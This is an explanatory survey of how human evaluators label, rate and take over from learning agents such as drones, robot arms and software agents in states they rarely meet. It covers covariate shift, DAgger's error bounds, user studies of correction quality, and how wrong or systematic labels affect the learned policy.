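# Human evaluators judging AI behaviour in situations outside their own experience

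## How a learning agent gets into situations its evaluators never meet

Many AI agents, including robots, vehicles and language models that operate software over many steps, learn from people who demonstrate a task, correct the agent while it works or judge the result. An *evaluator* is a person whose labels, ratings, comparisons or takeovers train or check an agent. While an agent is still learning, it makes mistakes that lead it into situations a competent person doing the same task would have avoided. The evaluator then has to judge its behaviour in situations they may have little or no experience of.

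In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) taught a small four-rotor drone to fly between trees using one cheap camera. The drone moved forward at a fixed speed of at most 1.5 metres a second, and its software decided only how far to swerve left or right. A human pilot flew it first while a computer recorded the camera images and the pilot's joystick commands. Pilots steer round a tree early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The controller that learned from them was imperfect, and sometimes flew directly at a trunk and got closer to it than the pilot ever had. It then needed a hard turn to avoid the trunk, but the recordings contained no such turns.

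The *state* is the situation an agent is in at one moment, here the drone's position and motion among the trees. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The *state distribution* is how often each state comes up, which depends on the policy or person in control. *Behaviour cloning* means training a policy to copy recorded human demonstrations, with no further human input. The policy is fitted to the pilot's state distribution, but when it flies the drone, its own actions produce a different one. Researchers call this mismatch *covariate shift*. An *unfamiliar state* is one the pilot rarely or never meets when flying the drone themselves, such as a spot just in front of a trunk for a good pilot.

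More recordings of the same kind do not help much. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cloned a human player's steering in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. Extra demonstration laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover. They saw the same problem in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, and the cloned policy often got stuck against one.

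### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a worst-case figure on the damage. Take a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Suppose the cloned policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Then

expected cost of the clone ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε.

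The bound has one factor of T because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps. It has a second because a policy that has left the expert's path may get every remaining step wrong, and up to T steps may remain. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, T²ε comes to 100 mistakes, the most a task of that length allows. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the expected number would be one. The bound is tight, because researchers have constructed problems where cloning does this badly.

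Most problems are easier than the worst case, and later theory has revised the limits in both directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, traced part of the quadratic growth to how the older analysis scored training errors. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner can represent the expert's rule and uses one rule throughout the task, the learner's shortfall against the expert grows only in proportion to T. Under those conditions, asking the expert further questions during training brings no general improvement. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clones did not do relatively worse on longer tasks.

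The problem is worse for robots that choose among continuous actions, such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that a clone's error in use can exceed its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a system where small disturbances die away on their own, if the clone is a smooth rule with no randomness. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that pick among varied options at random, can avoid this exponential growth, and so can cloning from demonstrations that are spread widely enough over the possible states. In a system where disturbances grow, no method that learns only by watching the expert can avoid it.

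How much of this matters in a given task depends on which states the expert visits. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) compare how often the learner and the expert visit each state. If the learner can represent the expert's rule exactly, plain cloning works, given enough data. If it cannot, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally, the ratio of the learner's frequency to the expert's stays finite, and recorded demonstrations plus a simulator can correct the mismatch. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many practical problems are of this kind. If the learner cannot match the expert and also reaches states that the expert never enters, the ratio is infinite, and someone has to tell the learner what to do in those states.

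That ratio matters for the evaluator as well as the learner, because the states where it is high are those where the learner most needs instruction and the expert gets least practice while doing the task. The expert may have experience that the recordings don't show. For example, a driver may have learned to handle a skid years before demonstrating a careful lap. But the training procedure doesn't guarantee such experience.

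Language-model agents drift in the same way. For an agent that repairs software, the state is the whole history of the session, including every file it has opened and command it has run, because all of that feeds into its next action. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far two such student agents strayed from the expert, a stronger model they had learned to copy. They ran each model 50 times on each of ten programming problems, turned every partial history into a list of numbers, and computed the distance between the student's cluster of histories and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. In one of their examples, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. An evaluator who would have found the bug in five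 turns would have had no reason to be in the position the student had reached by turn 29.

### DAgger and what it asks of the human

If the demonstrations come from the wrong states, an obvious remedy is to collect human answers in the right ones. Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in their 2010 paper, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation).

1. The expert does the task, and the computer trains a first policy on the recordings.
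2. That policy takes control and acts, mistakes included, while the computer records the states it reaches.
3. For each of those states the expert gives the action that the agent should have taken. The agent does not carry it out.
4. The computer adds the new pairs of state and action to all earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the policy that does best in a final check is the result.

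In a common variant, the expert also takes some of the actions in step 2, less often with each round. Early policies are poor, so without this help the expert would spend a lot of effort labelling states that a better policy will never visit.

The procedure worked on the problems where cloning had failed. In the kart game, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In the indoor drone tests with artificial trees, the pilot no longer had to step in on any of the 11 obstacle courses after three rounds.

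DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with about uTε, where u is the largest penalty that one wrong action can add if the expert then takes over. In one flight, the learner flies the first ten steps and the expert flies the rest. In another, the learner also flies the eleventh step before the expert takes over. The second flight adds a penalty only if the learner's eleventh action differs from the expert's, and that penalty is at most u. Such disagreement has an average probability of ε. It takes T of these comparisons to get from a flight wholly under the expert's control to one wholly under the learner's, so the total added penalty is at most uTε. For the task of 100 steps with a 1 per cent error rate, and with u equal to 5, the bound is 5 instead of 100.

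The ε in this formula is the error rate on states the learner itself visited during training, whereas the ε in the cloning bound is the error rate on the expert's states. The first may well be larger, because getting out of trouble can take more complicated actions than staying out of it. The factor u is small only if mistakes are recoverable. If a drone can still swerve after a bad command, the mistake does a few steps' worth of damage. Where a single wrong move can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for cloning.

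DAgger also assumes that the expert can give the right action in any state the learner reaches. The algorithm applies the expert's policy to whatever state turns up. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, openly assume access to a supervisor who can label a given state, perhaps with some random error. The planning program that taught the Mario agent met this requirement almost perfectly, since it could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact consequences of each move. A person can't run such a simulation and learns the right action largely by doing the task, so their experience comes mostly from the states that doing it well leads to. The drone's pilot had trouble supplying good labels, and Spencer and colleagues consider live questioning of human experts impractical in many settings.

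Recent work on software agents avoids the difficulty by using a model instead of a human. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a larger language model label every state that a smaller one reached. The smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, then solved 27.3 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, which was 3.9 points more than the best rival training method achieved. The result is good evidence that labels from the learner's own states are worth having, but little evidence about whether people could have provided them. A model returns some action for any history it is given. A person who feels obliged to answer usually will too, and in the training data guesses look the same as answers based on experience.

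### Kinds of feedback and the parts of a judgement

DAgger uses one of several kinds of input that a person can give during training. In a *demonstration*, the person does the task. In a *retrospective label*, which is what DAgger collects, the person watches the agent and says what action it should have taken, without affecting what happens. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this as asking whether the expert agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done. In a *takeover*, the evaluator takes control and acts in the agent's place for a while. A *rating* scores an action or a whole run, and a *comparison* picks the better of two. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, review ratings and comparisons as alternatives for tasks that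 are too hard for people to demonstrate.

Current robot training combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, started with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then let the robot work alone, labelled each attempt as a success or failure and had experts take over when it went wrong. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the robot's output. *OopsieRecover* (2026) describes a system that keeps the human's corrective actions, the steps just before the takeover, as evidence of what was going wrong, and the steps after the robot regained control.

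Whatever form the evaluation takes, the evaluator has to get three things right: what the state is, what will follow from an action, and how good that outcome is. These correspond to the states, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and the rewards in the standard mathematical description of a sequential task. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a hypothetical robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it away. Someone judging its work must see where the cup is and whether the gripper is holding it, and must predict whether the grip will hold under the tap. They also need a standard of cleanliness, because a perfect sequence of washing motions can still leave a dirty cup. A person can be reliable on any one of these judgements and wrong on another.

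| Feedback | What state is it? | What will follow? | How good is the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Mostly states that the person's own skill leads to | Each effect shows before the next action is due | Implicit in the choice of actions |
| Retrospective label | Any state the agent reached, often seen through a camera or a log | The person must imagine it, since the labelled action never happens | Implicit in the choice of action |
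| Takeover | Any state the agent reached, often at short notice | Beforehand, whether the agent would fail if left alone; afterwards the effects show | How much risk to accept before stepping in |
| Rating | Whatever the agent did, as far as the evaluator can observe it | Whatever happens after the observed part ends | A score on some scale |
| Comparison | Two behaviours, which may pass through different states | The same, for both | Only which of the two is better |

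Labelling actions afterwards is harder than it looks. A demonstrator who turns too sharply sees the drone veer and eases off. Laskey and colleagues point out that someone labelling afterwards must predict how the drone would have responded, and never finds out whether the prediction was right. The label also doesn't show how serious a mistake is. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, note that methods like DAgger neither need nor benefit from information about how bad each action's consequences are. A wrong turn in open air can therefore carry the same weight in training as one that crashes the drone into a tree.

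Ratings and comparisons require less knowledge than labels, because the evaluator does not have to know the right action. Zhang and colleagues compare the evaluator to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful advice. The analogy is fair about skill, but a coach has usually watched the event many hundreds of times and recognises the positions an athlete gets into and what tends to follow from them. An evaluator facing an unfamiliar state may lack that experience, and a rating then depends on the same guesses about state and consequence as a label does.

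## What robot-teaching studies measured

Few researchers have set out to test how well people judge a robot in states they would not have reached themselves. Most of the evidence comes from small studies meant mainly to compare ways of training a robot. It shows fairly clearly that people's answers get worse when their commands have no effect on the robot. The evidence about unfamiliar states is weaker, because something else nearly always changed along with the state.

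### Steering a drone that doesn't respond

Ross and colleagues used DAgger to train a drone to fly through a forest. After the first round, the learned controller flew the drone, and the pilots' joystick commands served only as training labels. Pilots could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but they had more trouble judging how far it should turn. They often turned too hard because the camera view no longer moved in response to the joystick. Training on such labels can quickly make the controller fly worse.

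To give the pilots some of the missing feedback, the researchers drew a vertical line on the camera image that moved left or right with the joystick and marked roughly where the drone would go. Pilots could move the joystick until the line was clear of a tree trunk, and their commands improved. But the line showed only the immediate effect of a command, not what would come into view after the turn, such as another tree.

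The pilots also reacted late because they were watching the drone rather than flying it, and had to see it turn before they could respond. If the drone suddenly swung towards a tree, the correct command changed at once but the pilot responded a moment later, so the computer paired the pilot's command with the wrong picture. At 1.5 metres a second, the drone would move almost half a metre if a pilot took 0.3 seconds to react. Pilots who tried to make up for the delay by hurrying gave less accurate commands.

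Because the pilots took 0.3 seconds to react, Ross and colleagues let them label a recording after the flight, played at a third of the original speed. The drone in the recording then moves only about 15 centimetres before the pilot reacts. A faster drone would need a slower replay to keep that distance the same.

The researchers reported these observations from practice, but did not count the bad labels or compare systems trained with and without the line and the slow replay. The finished system avoided more than 680 trees over more than three kilometres of flight, so the labels were good enough for that task. Both remedies address the loss of control, so even a pilot who knew exactly what to do in front of a trunk would have needed them.

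To save the drone, the pilots could take over or force an emergency landing when a crash was close, so they did not label every state it could have reached. DAgger's guarantee still holds if some policy can stay within the remaining safe region. But the data mostly lacked the last moments before a collision, which a good pilot knows least from personal flying, and the experiment did not measure how well the pilots would have labelled them.

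### Labels and demonstrations from the same people

Laskey and colleagues measured the drawbacks of retrospective labels. Their robot arm, which could rotate at its base and extend or retract, had to push one block away from a cluster of four. An attempt succeeded if the centre of at least one block ended up 10 centimetres or more from the centres of all the others. The robot was trained by ten students at the University of California, Berkeley, who knew robotics but not the training methods under test.

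Each student watched a trained robot do the task, practised both ways of teaching five times, and then drove the arm through 20 demonstrations with a game controller. Each student then gave 40 more demonstrations and labelled 40 runs in which the robot acted on its own policy, in two rounds of 20. Some students did the demonstrations first and others the labels, so that practice would not favour either method. This produced two policies per student, each from 60 runs, which the researchers tested on 30 new arrangements of the blocks. The policies that learned from demonstrations alone succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for those that learned partly from labels.

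The students already had versions of both remedies from the drone project. They labelled a video at half speed, and an overlay showed the size of the movement they were asking for. Their labels still led to worse policies. The input device may be part of the reason, since they demonstrated with a game controller and labelled with a mouse.

Bad labels may have caused the gap. The robot's own runs also took it into awkward positions, where the arm had to back up or change direction quickly, and such manoeuvres may be hard for a network to learn even from perfect labels. Laskey and colleagues checked how closely each policy predicted the human's answers on runs kept out of training. The policy trained on labels had an average error of 3.4 millimetres in extension and 0.014 radians in rotation, compared with 2.1 millimetres and 0.009 radians for the policy trained on demonstrations.

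They describe these differences as statistically significant. But the figures for labels have standard errors of 1.0 millimetre and 0.003 radians, and if the two sets of results are treated as independent, the gaps are only about 1.3 and 1.6 times their own standard errors. The check also doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because inconsistent labels and complicated manoeuvres are both hard for a network to predict.

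In a follow-up test of the labels themselves, five of the students each drove the arm through five more demonstrations, then used the labelling interface to try to reproduce the commands they had just given. The correlation between the labels and the original commands was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extension, where 1 would mean the labels tracked the commands perfectly. Squaring these figures shows that the labels accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in the rotation commands and about 5 per cent of the variation in the extension commands.

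Exaggerating every turn by the same factor does not lower a correlation. A student who always asked for twice the original turn would have scored 1. So over-steering like the drone pilots' cannot by itself explain the low figures, unless the five students exaggerated to very different degrees. The students' labels also varied in ways that their driving had not.

The figures may still understate how good the labels were. If the students extended the arm at a fairly steady rate during most of a run, there was little variation for the labels to match. The test also didn't include a second drive through the same positions for comparison. People don't repeat their own movements exactly, so without that comparison it is hard to know how high a correlation to expect from a good label.

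### Corrections during a takeover

When evaluators take over, they regain control in a state that the agent's actions led to. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied takeovers by eight people with experience controlling robots remotely. Each of them supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. They watched two camera views and could take control at any time with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs contained about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps, and people were in control for roughly 40,000 of those steps.

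To score the human actions, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task, together with a *value function*. This is a network that estimates how good a state or action is, which here amounts to how soon the robot could finish from there. They scored an action a in state s as

score(s, a) = n(s, a) / n(s, a\*),

where n(s, a) is the estimated number of steps to the goal after action a, and a\* is the reference policy's action. A score of 1 is as good as the reference. If the goal is 20 steps away, an action with a score of 2 leaves the robot needing 40.

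Human demonstrations scored 1.91 on average, and corrections during takeovers scored 3.16. Corrections scored worse than demonstrations for every participant. Because the score is a ratio, the same mistake raises it more when it happens close to the goal. An action that adds four steps scores 3 when two steps remain but 1.2 when 20 remain.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also measured the efficiency of each takeover as a whole. They divided the reduction in estimated distance to the goal by the number of steps the person used. A result of 1 means the person moved as efficiently as the reference policy, and a negative result means the robot ended further from the goal than it started. The result was below 1 in 83 per cent of takeovers and negative in 30.1 per cent.

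A third measure compared the person's action with what the robot would have done at the same moment. Depending on the participant, the human action was better in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, whereas choosing between the two actions at random would give 50 per cent. Corrections therefore helped on average, but at the bottom of the range they were barely better than the robot's own actions.

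All these figures depend on a learned value function. An accurate one would give a person full credit for backing away from a bad grip when the task required it. This one learned from the states that came up while its own policy was training, so its estimates may have been poor when someone steered the arm into a position that was rare in that training. The value function may therefore suffer from covariate shift in the same states where the researchers needed it to assess people.

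People may also have had a different but good solution in mind. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the robot's final policies often chose different actions from the humans in the same states, although both succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. They think this is most likely because the tasks have several solutions. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left when the robot has learned to grasp it from the right. The supervisor can't see the robot's whole plan, and may interrupt a workable approach from one side to start one from the other. A value function trained mostly on grasps from the right could then score a grasp from the left as a mistake.

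The study also looked at when people took over from the robot. They tended to do so after progress towards the goal had stalled or reversed. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, although training methods often assume that people take over because the robot's latest action is bad. In data kept aside for testing, a simple rule based on stalled progress caught 61 per cent of the takeovers, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on bad single actions.

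Stalling only partly explains when participants took over from the robot. Of the moments that the progress rule picked out as stalls, 17.5 per cent were real takeovers, about twice the 8.4 per cent that random guessing achieved. Participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers gave them that criterion beforehand, the link between stalls and takeovers partly reflects those instructions.

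Because people wait for the robot to stall before correcting it, it has often been stuck for some time when they take over, in a position that a competent operator would probably have avoided. The comparison between corrections and demonstrations is therefore the closest any of these studies comes to measuring unfamiliarity, though it is still an indirect measure. Each training run had about 80 attempts with the same starting pose and goal, so participants saw many failures and could get used to them, and nobody asked them which states felt new.

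### Problems caused by the handover

A person who takes over also has to start in the middle of a movement, which on complicated robots can spoil a correction even when the person knows exactly what to do. *ROVE* (2026) describes a humanoid robot with dexterous hands whose operator wears motion-capture equipment. When a supervisor sees a failure coming, the robot pauses and the operator tries to match its posture before taking control. Even highly skilled operators often first hesitated or pulled the hand back while they adapted to the robot's position. The reasons include the lack of touch feedback, the robot's joint limits and errors in translating human movements into robot ones.

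These awkward first moments end up in the training data. In *ROVE*, a policy that copied every human correction often moved hesitantly and did worse on both test tasks than one trained on demonstrations alone. When the researchers had their own training method treat the awkward phase as part of the recovery, success at wiping a whiteboard fell from 65 to 50 per cent. Each policy had 20 trials, so the difference was three trials.

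Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, isolated one cause of failures when a person takes over from a robot. Their robot had two arms and two hands with many joints, and the operator controlled the hands with gloves. In an ordinary takeover, the robot's fingers immediately move to match the operator's. If the robot is gripping a drill and the operator's hand is open, the robot lets go. The new system copies only the changes in the operator's hand after the takeover, so the robot's hand doesn't move if the operator's hand stays still. This cut the sudden jump in commands by 99.8 per cent and grasp failures by 87.5 per cent.

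Policies trained on the corrections that people made with this system did 19 per cent better, on average over three long tasks, than policies given the same duration of ordinary demonstrations. This doesn't prove that each corrective action was as good as a demonstrated one, because the corrections were recorded in states that the robot actually reached, which can outweigh some loss of quality. The operators could also leave most of the control to the policy and make only small adjustments. Even so, Li and colleagues give a reason not to blame all poor corrections on poor judgement.

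*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) reports the same mismatch and notes that the movements people make to match the robot's pose can end up in the correction data. Its remedy is to go back to shortly before the takeover, align the operator's pose with the robot's, and blend the hand commands over two seconds.

Participants in *Q-OIL* used a mouse that moved the simulated arm by small amounts from its current position, so their hands did not have to match the robot's. A sudden jump in the arm's position therefore probably does not explain their scores. They still had to work out what the arm was doing and decide what to do next when the movement was already going wrong, whereas a demonstrator plans the movement from the start.

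### Deciding whether to step in

Evaluators can go wrong before they make any correction. In robot teaching, a person who fails to stop a mistake makes a *false acceptance* (approving bad work), and one who interrupts a successful movement makes a *false rejection* (turning down good work). Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both errors in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, using a task that needs almost no expertise.

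Sixty people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. They could push the arm onto a better course at any time. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that successful trials would earn them a bonus. In fact the robot followed a script. For half the participants it was on course to succeed in 75 per cent of trials, and for the other half in 25 per cent. The researchers also varied how clearly the arm's movements showed where it was heading.

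People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the poor robot and to give unnecessary ones to the good robot. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the good robot too much and miss its mistakes, and distrust the poor robot and correct it needlessly. People also reacted to smaller deviations by the good robot, both when its movements took the direct path and when they made its goal obvious. Effort may have contributed, because the poor robot needed 48 corrections in 64 trials and the good one only 16, so letting mistakes pass saved more work over a session with the poor robot.

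The script fixed the outcome of every uncorrected movement, so Wang and colleagues knew whether a correction was necessary without a learned value function. Their participants also had no trouble understanding what success looked like. The errors therefore show how far evaluators can go wrong in an easy and familiar task. Researchers studying unfamiliar states have to compare their results with errors like these, because otherwise they would attribute every error to unfamiliarity.

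The same study found that people who used more physical effort gave more precise corrections. An imprecise correction may therefore come from someone who knew where the arm should go but did not want to push it all the way there. Methods that treat each correction as the person's best answer do not account for this possibility.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) studies when people step in to correct a robot, using the same kind of experiment, again with 64 trials and a scripted robot. People first corrected the robot at many points in its movement, both early and late, so the timing of a takeover is a poor guide to exactly when the robot began to go wrong.

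Other recent user studies have mostly asked people for their impressions. In *MILE* (2025), volunteers took over from a robot whenever they liked during five runs, and rated its behaviour before and after it had learned from them. Most found the method adequate in effectiveness and speed of adaptation. *BlenDAgger* (2026) compares ordinary takeovers with a system that blends human and robot commands. The 14 participants in the analysis had almost no experience with robot arms, and one set of questions asked whether they had known when the robot needed correction. The answers can show how confident people felt, but that is a poor substitute for counting their right and wrong decisions, especially when they are beginners.

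### Separating loss of control from unfamiliarity

An evaluator's answer can be worse when the state is unfamiliar or when the evaluator is watching instead of acting. The table groups the main findings by which of these conditions applied.

| | Evaluator in control | Evaluator watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar state** | Ordinary demonstrations. Average score of 1.91 in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, where 1 is best | Labels for people's own runs. Correlations of 0.60 and 0.22 in the follow-up by Laskey and colleagues |
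| **Unfamiliar state** | Takeovers. Average score of 3.16 in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, with the handover as an extra difficulty | Labels for the agent's runs. Over-steering and delay, without figures, in the drone project by Ross and colleagues; a 40 per cent success rate after training, against 60 for demonstrations, in the main study by Laskey and colleagues |

A comparison across a row keeps the kind of state the same and shows the effect of losing control. A comparison down a column keeps the person's role the same and shows the effect of unfamiliarity. The 60 and 40 per cent success rates come from opposite corners, because the students in that study went from acting in states they had chosen to watching states that the robot had chosen. If E is the average error in the human's answers, the difference between those corners is

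E(unfamiliar, watching) − E(familiar, in control) = effect of watching + effect of unfamiliarity + any extra effect of the two together.

The extra effect could be large. A pilot may need only a line on a screen to label a gentle turn in open space, but close to a tree trunk the pilot also has to know how sharply the drone can turn at that speed, which the line doesn't show. Success rates after training complicate this further, because they depend both on how good the answers are and on how easily the robot can learn from them.

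The correlation test by Laskey and colleagues is the best evidence on how people judge from watching alone. The students labelled positions they had just driven through, so unfamiliarity can't explain why their labels didn't match their driving. The test involved only five people and one simple robot arm, but the low correlation for extension is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can simply state what they would have done.

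The scores of 1.91 and 3.16 are the best evidence on unfamiliarity alone, since a person was in control both times. But the corrections began in mid-motion, in positions that may be difficult for anyone. A driver who often practises recovering from skids would probably still drive less precisely during a skid than on a dry straight road. The gap between the scores is therefore best read as an upper limit on what unfamiliarity contributed, and the limit is rough because the scores rest on a learned value function.

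A comparison of two studies suggests that it matters a good deal whether the human controls the robot. Both studies used the robot's own states. Laskey and colleagues took control away from the human, and their policies did worse than those trained on demonstrations. Li and colleagues let the human act and smoothed the handover, and their policies did better than those trained on demonstrations. This is only a hint, because the robots, tasks and learning methods were so different. The humanoid in *ROVE* shows that control doesn't help if the handover itself produces bad data.

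None of these studies tests all four combinations of state and response with the same people and task. An experiment that did would stop a simulated robot in states from each person's own runs and from a learner's runs. In half of the cases the person would label the right action, and in the other half they would take over after enough time to get ready. The simulator could then play out each answer to show its outcome, without relying on a learned value function. The researchers would also have to record how often each person had met similar states before, because a state that the robot reached by mistake may not be new to the person judging it.

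### The claim that people cannot judge far-off states

Papers on robot teaching often treat it as a known fact that people have trouble judging states they would not have visited. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) says that a learner may reach states "significantly far from those the human supervisor would visit", and that this makes it hard for people to judge correct behaviour without interacting with the environment themselves. This claim combines the effects of unfamiliarity and loss of control, and the two sources cited for it do not measure them separately.

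One cited paper, *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), describes a program that adjusts a person's commands while the person is steering. Twelve people used it to land a spacecraft in a video game, and four used it to fly a real drone. The participants operated the vehicles, and nobody asked them to judge a learner's behaviour in distant states. The most relevant passage is about control. Citing Laskey and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues warn that people's commands may get worse if the program keeps ignoring them, because people rely on seeing the effects of their actions.

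The other citation is to a 2020 conference paper, which Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues expanded into *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). The longer version mentions states that an expert would never visit, again citing Laskey and colleagues, and argues that questions about them are unnecessary because a good learner would not visit them either. It also describes human feedback as degraded by delay and over-correction, but attributes this to the expert's lack of control, citing the drone project by Ross and colleagues. The experiments used simulated experts and a human driver supervising a small model car, and measured how quickly the car learned, not whether labels were correct.

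Hoque and colleagues did not test it either. In their simulations, a computer program acted as the supervisor. A human supervised the physical robot as it smoothed and folded cloth, and the researchers counted the robot's successes and the times control passed between the robot and the human.

The citations therefore lead back to the two projects at the start of this section. Ross and colleagues saw pilots over-steer and react late. They attributed the over-steering to missing feedback, and the delay to pilots having to react to what the drone did instead of what they expected it to do. Both problems arise because the pilot is no longer flying. Laskey and colleagues found a difference in success rates, but the students had lost control and moved to the robot's states at the same time. The claim is plausible, but these papers repeat it without measuring it.

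*RoboCopilot* (2025) makes a narrower claim, that people find it hard to relabel a robot's actions afterwards, especially when the robot is handling objects. The correlation test directly supports this claim, because the students could not reliably reproduce their own commands even for runs they had just completed.

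## What bad labels do to the agent that learns from them

Labels can harm an agent in two ways. A label may be wrong, as when an evaluator tells a drone to turn left towards a tree. Or it may be right but unhelpful, because the agent's model is too simple to learn it or because it concerns a state that a competent agent would never reach. Better evaluators would give fewer wrong labels, but even correct labels in every state can make the final policy worse.

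### How wrong labels weaken DAgger's guarantee

The worst-case bounds, T²ε for behaviour cloning and about uTε for DAgger, give a rough idea of how much harm wrong labels can do. Suppose a task has 100 steps (T = 100), the agent departs from its training labels 0.2 per cent of the time (ε = 0.002), and the largest penalty for a single wrong action is 1 (u = 1). The bound for cloning is then 100² × 0.002 = 20. The bound for DAgger with perfect labels is about 1 × 100 × 0.002 = 0.2.

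Suppose that 30 per cent of the states the agent visits are unfamiliar to the evaluator, who gives the wrong action in half of them, so that 15 per cent of all labels are wrong. An agent that copies the labels almost perfectly takes the wrong action in up to 0.15 + 0.002 = 0.152 of the states, and DAgger's bound rises to 15.2. If mistakes are harder to recover from and u is 2, the bound is 30.4, which is worse than cloning's bound. With u at 2, the two bounds are equal when about a fifth of the visited states are unfamiliar.

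These are worst-case bounds, and real agents usually do much better than either. The shares of 30 per cent and one half are invented, since no robot-teaching study has measured them. The example also keeps the share of unfamiliar states fixed, but in practice DAgger's later policies should make fewer mistakes and reach fewer such states. Wrong labels slow that improvement because they don't teach the agent how to recover from its mistakes.

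### Random and systematic errors

The effect of wrong labels also depends on whether they are all wrong in the same way. Laskey and colleagues tested random errors in a simulation where a robot had to reach a goal on a 15 by 15 grid while avoiding penalty squares. A program that knew the best move in every square supplied the labels, but the researchers replaced its label with a random one 30 per cent of the time. Robots trained with DAgger or on demonstrations still reached the program's level of performance, but they needed more data.

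The robot had five possible actions. If a random label is equally likely to be any of them, the correct action still appears 76 per cent of the time and each wrong one 6 per cent. Once a square has enough labels, the correct action is the most common one, so a model that picks the most common label gets that square right.

If the evaluator makes the same mistake every time, more data only makes the model more confident in the wrong action. The drone pilots' habit of turning too hard is partly an error of this kind, because averaging many exaggerated turns still gives an exaggerated one.

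Most human error probably lies somewhere in between. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, worked out how lopsided the errors can be before the correct action is lost. Suppose each state has one correct action and the expert errs with probability η. When the expert errs, no single action comes up with a probability above ρ. The correct action then appears at least 1 − η of the time, and any wrong action at most ηρ of the time. The correct action is therefore always the most common if

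η(1 + ρ) < 1.

They proved that under this condition, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the expert's true policy by requesting enough labels in the states it reaches.

In the earlier example, half the labels in unfamiliar states are wrong, so η is 0.5. If the errors are spread evenly over ten actions, ρ is 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.55 and the correct action is by far the most common label. If the evaluator always makes the same mistake, ρ is 1 and the left-hand side is exactly 1. The correct and the wrong action are then equally common, and the agent can't tell them apart however many labels it gets. Sriraman and colleagues assume the same error rate in every state, but a person's errors are likely to cluster in unfamiliar ones. An average of 15 per cent wrong labels meets their condition, yet the agent may still learn nothing reliable in the states where the rate is 50 per cent.

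A trainer can't always tell from the labels alone which ones are errors. If someone tells a drone to swerve left in 70 per cent of cases and right in 30 per cent, they may know that left is correct and sometimes slip, or they may believe that a mixture of both is best. Sriraman and colleagues show that two such experts can produce identical labels, so the trainer needs outside knowledge of how the person errs.

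### Good performers can be poor teachers

Trainers often choose evaluators based on how well they do the task themselves. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) tested this choice in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, with software agents as teachers. A simulated robot had to wipe both halves of a table and move a cup out of the way. The task had 53 states and two routes to a clean table, a short one through 23 states and a long one through 31. The candidate teachers first learned the task alone over 3,000 attempts.

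One of the agents, a specialist, nearly always took the short route. It had the highest average score, 0.111 per attempt, on a scale that gave 1 for finishing, −1 for failing and −0.01 for every other step. It had never visited some of the states on the long route. Another agent, which the researchers called a polymath, had used both routes about equally and averaged −0.004. A third preferred the long route and averaged −0.178. It had made the most state visits of the three, but most of them were to the same few states.

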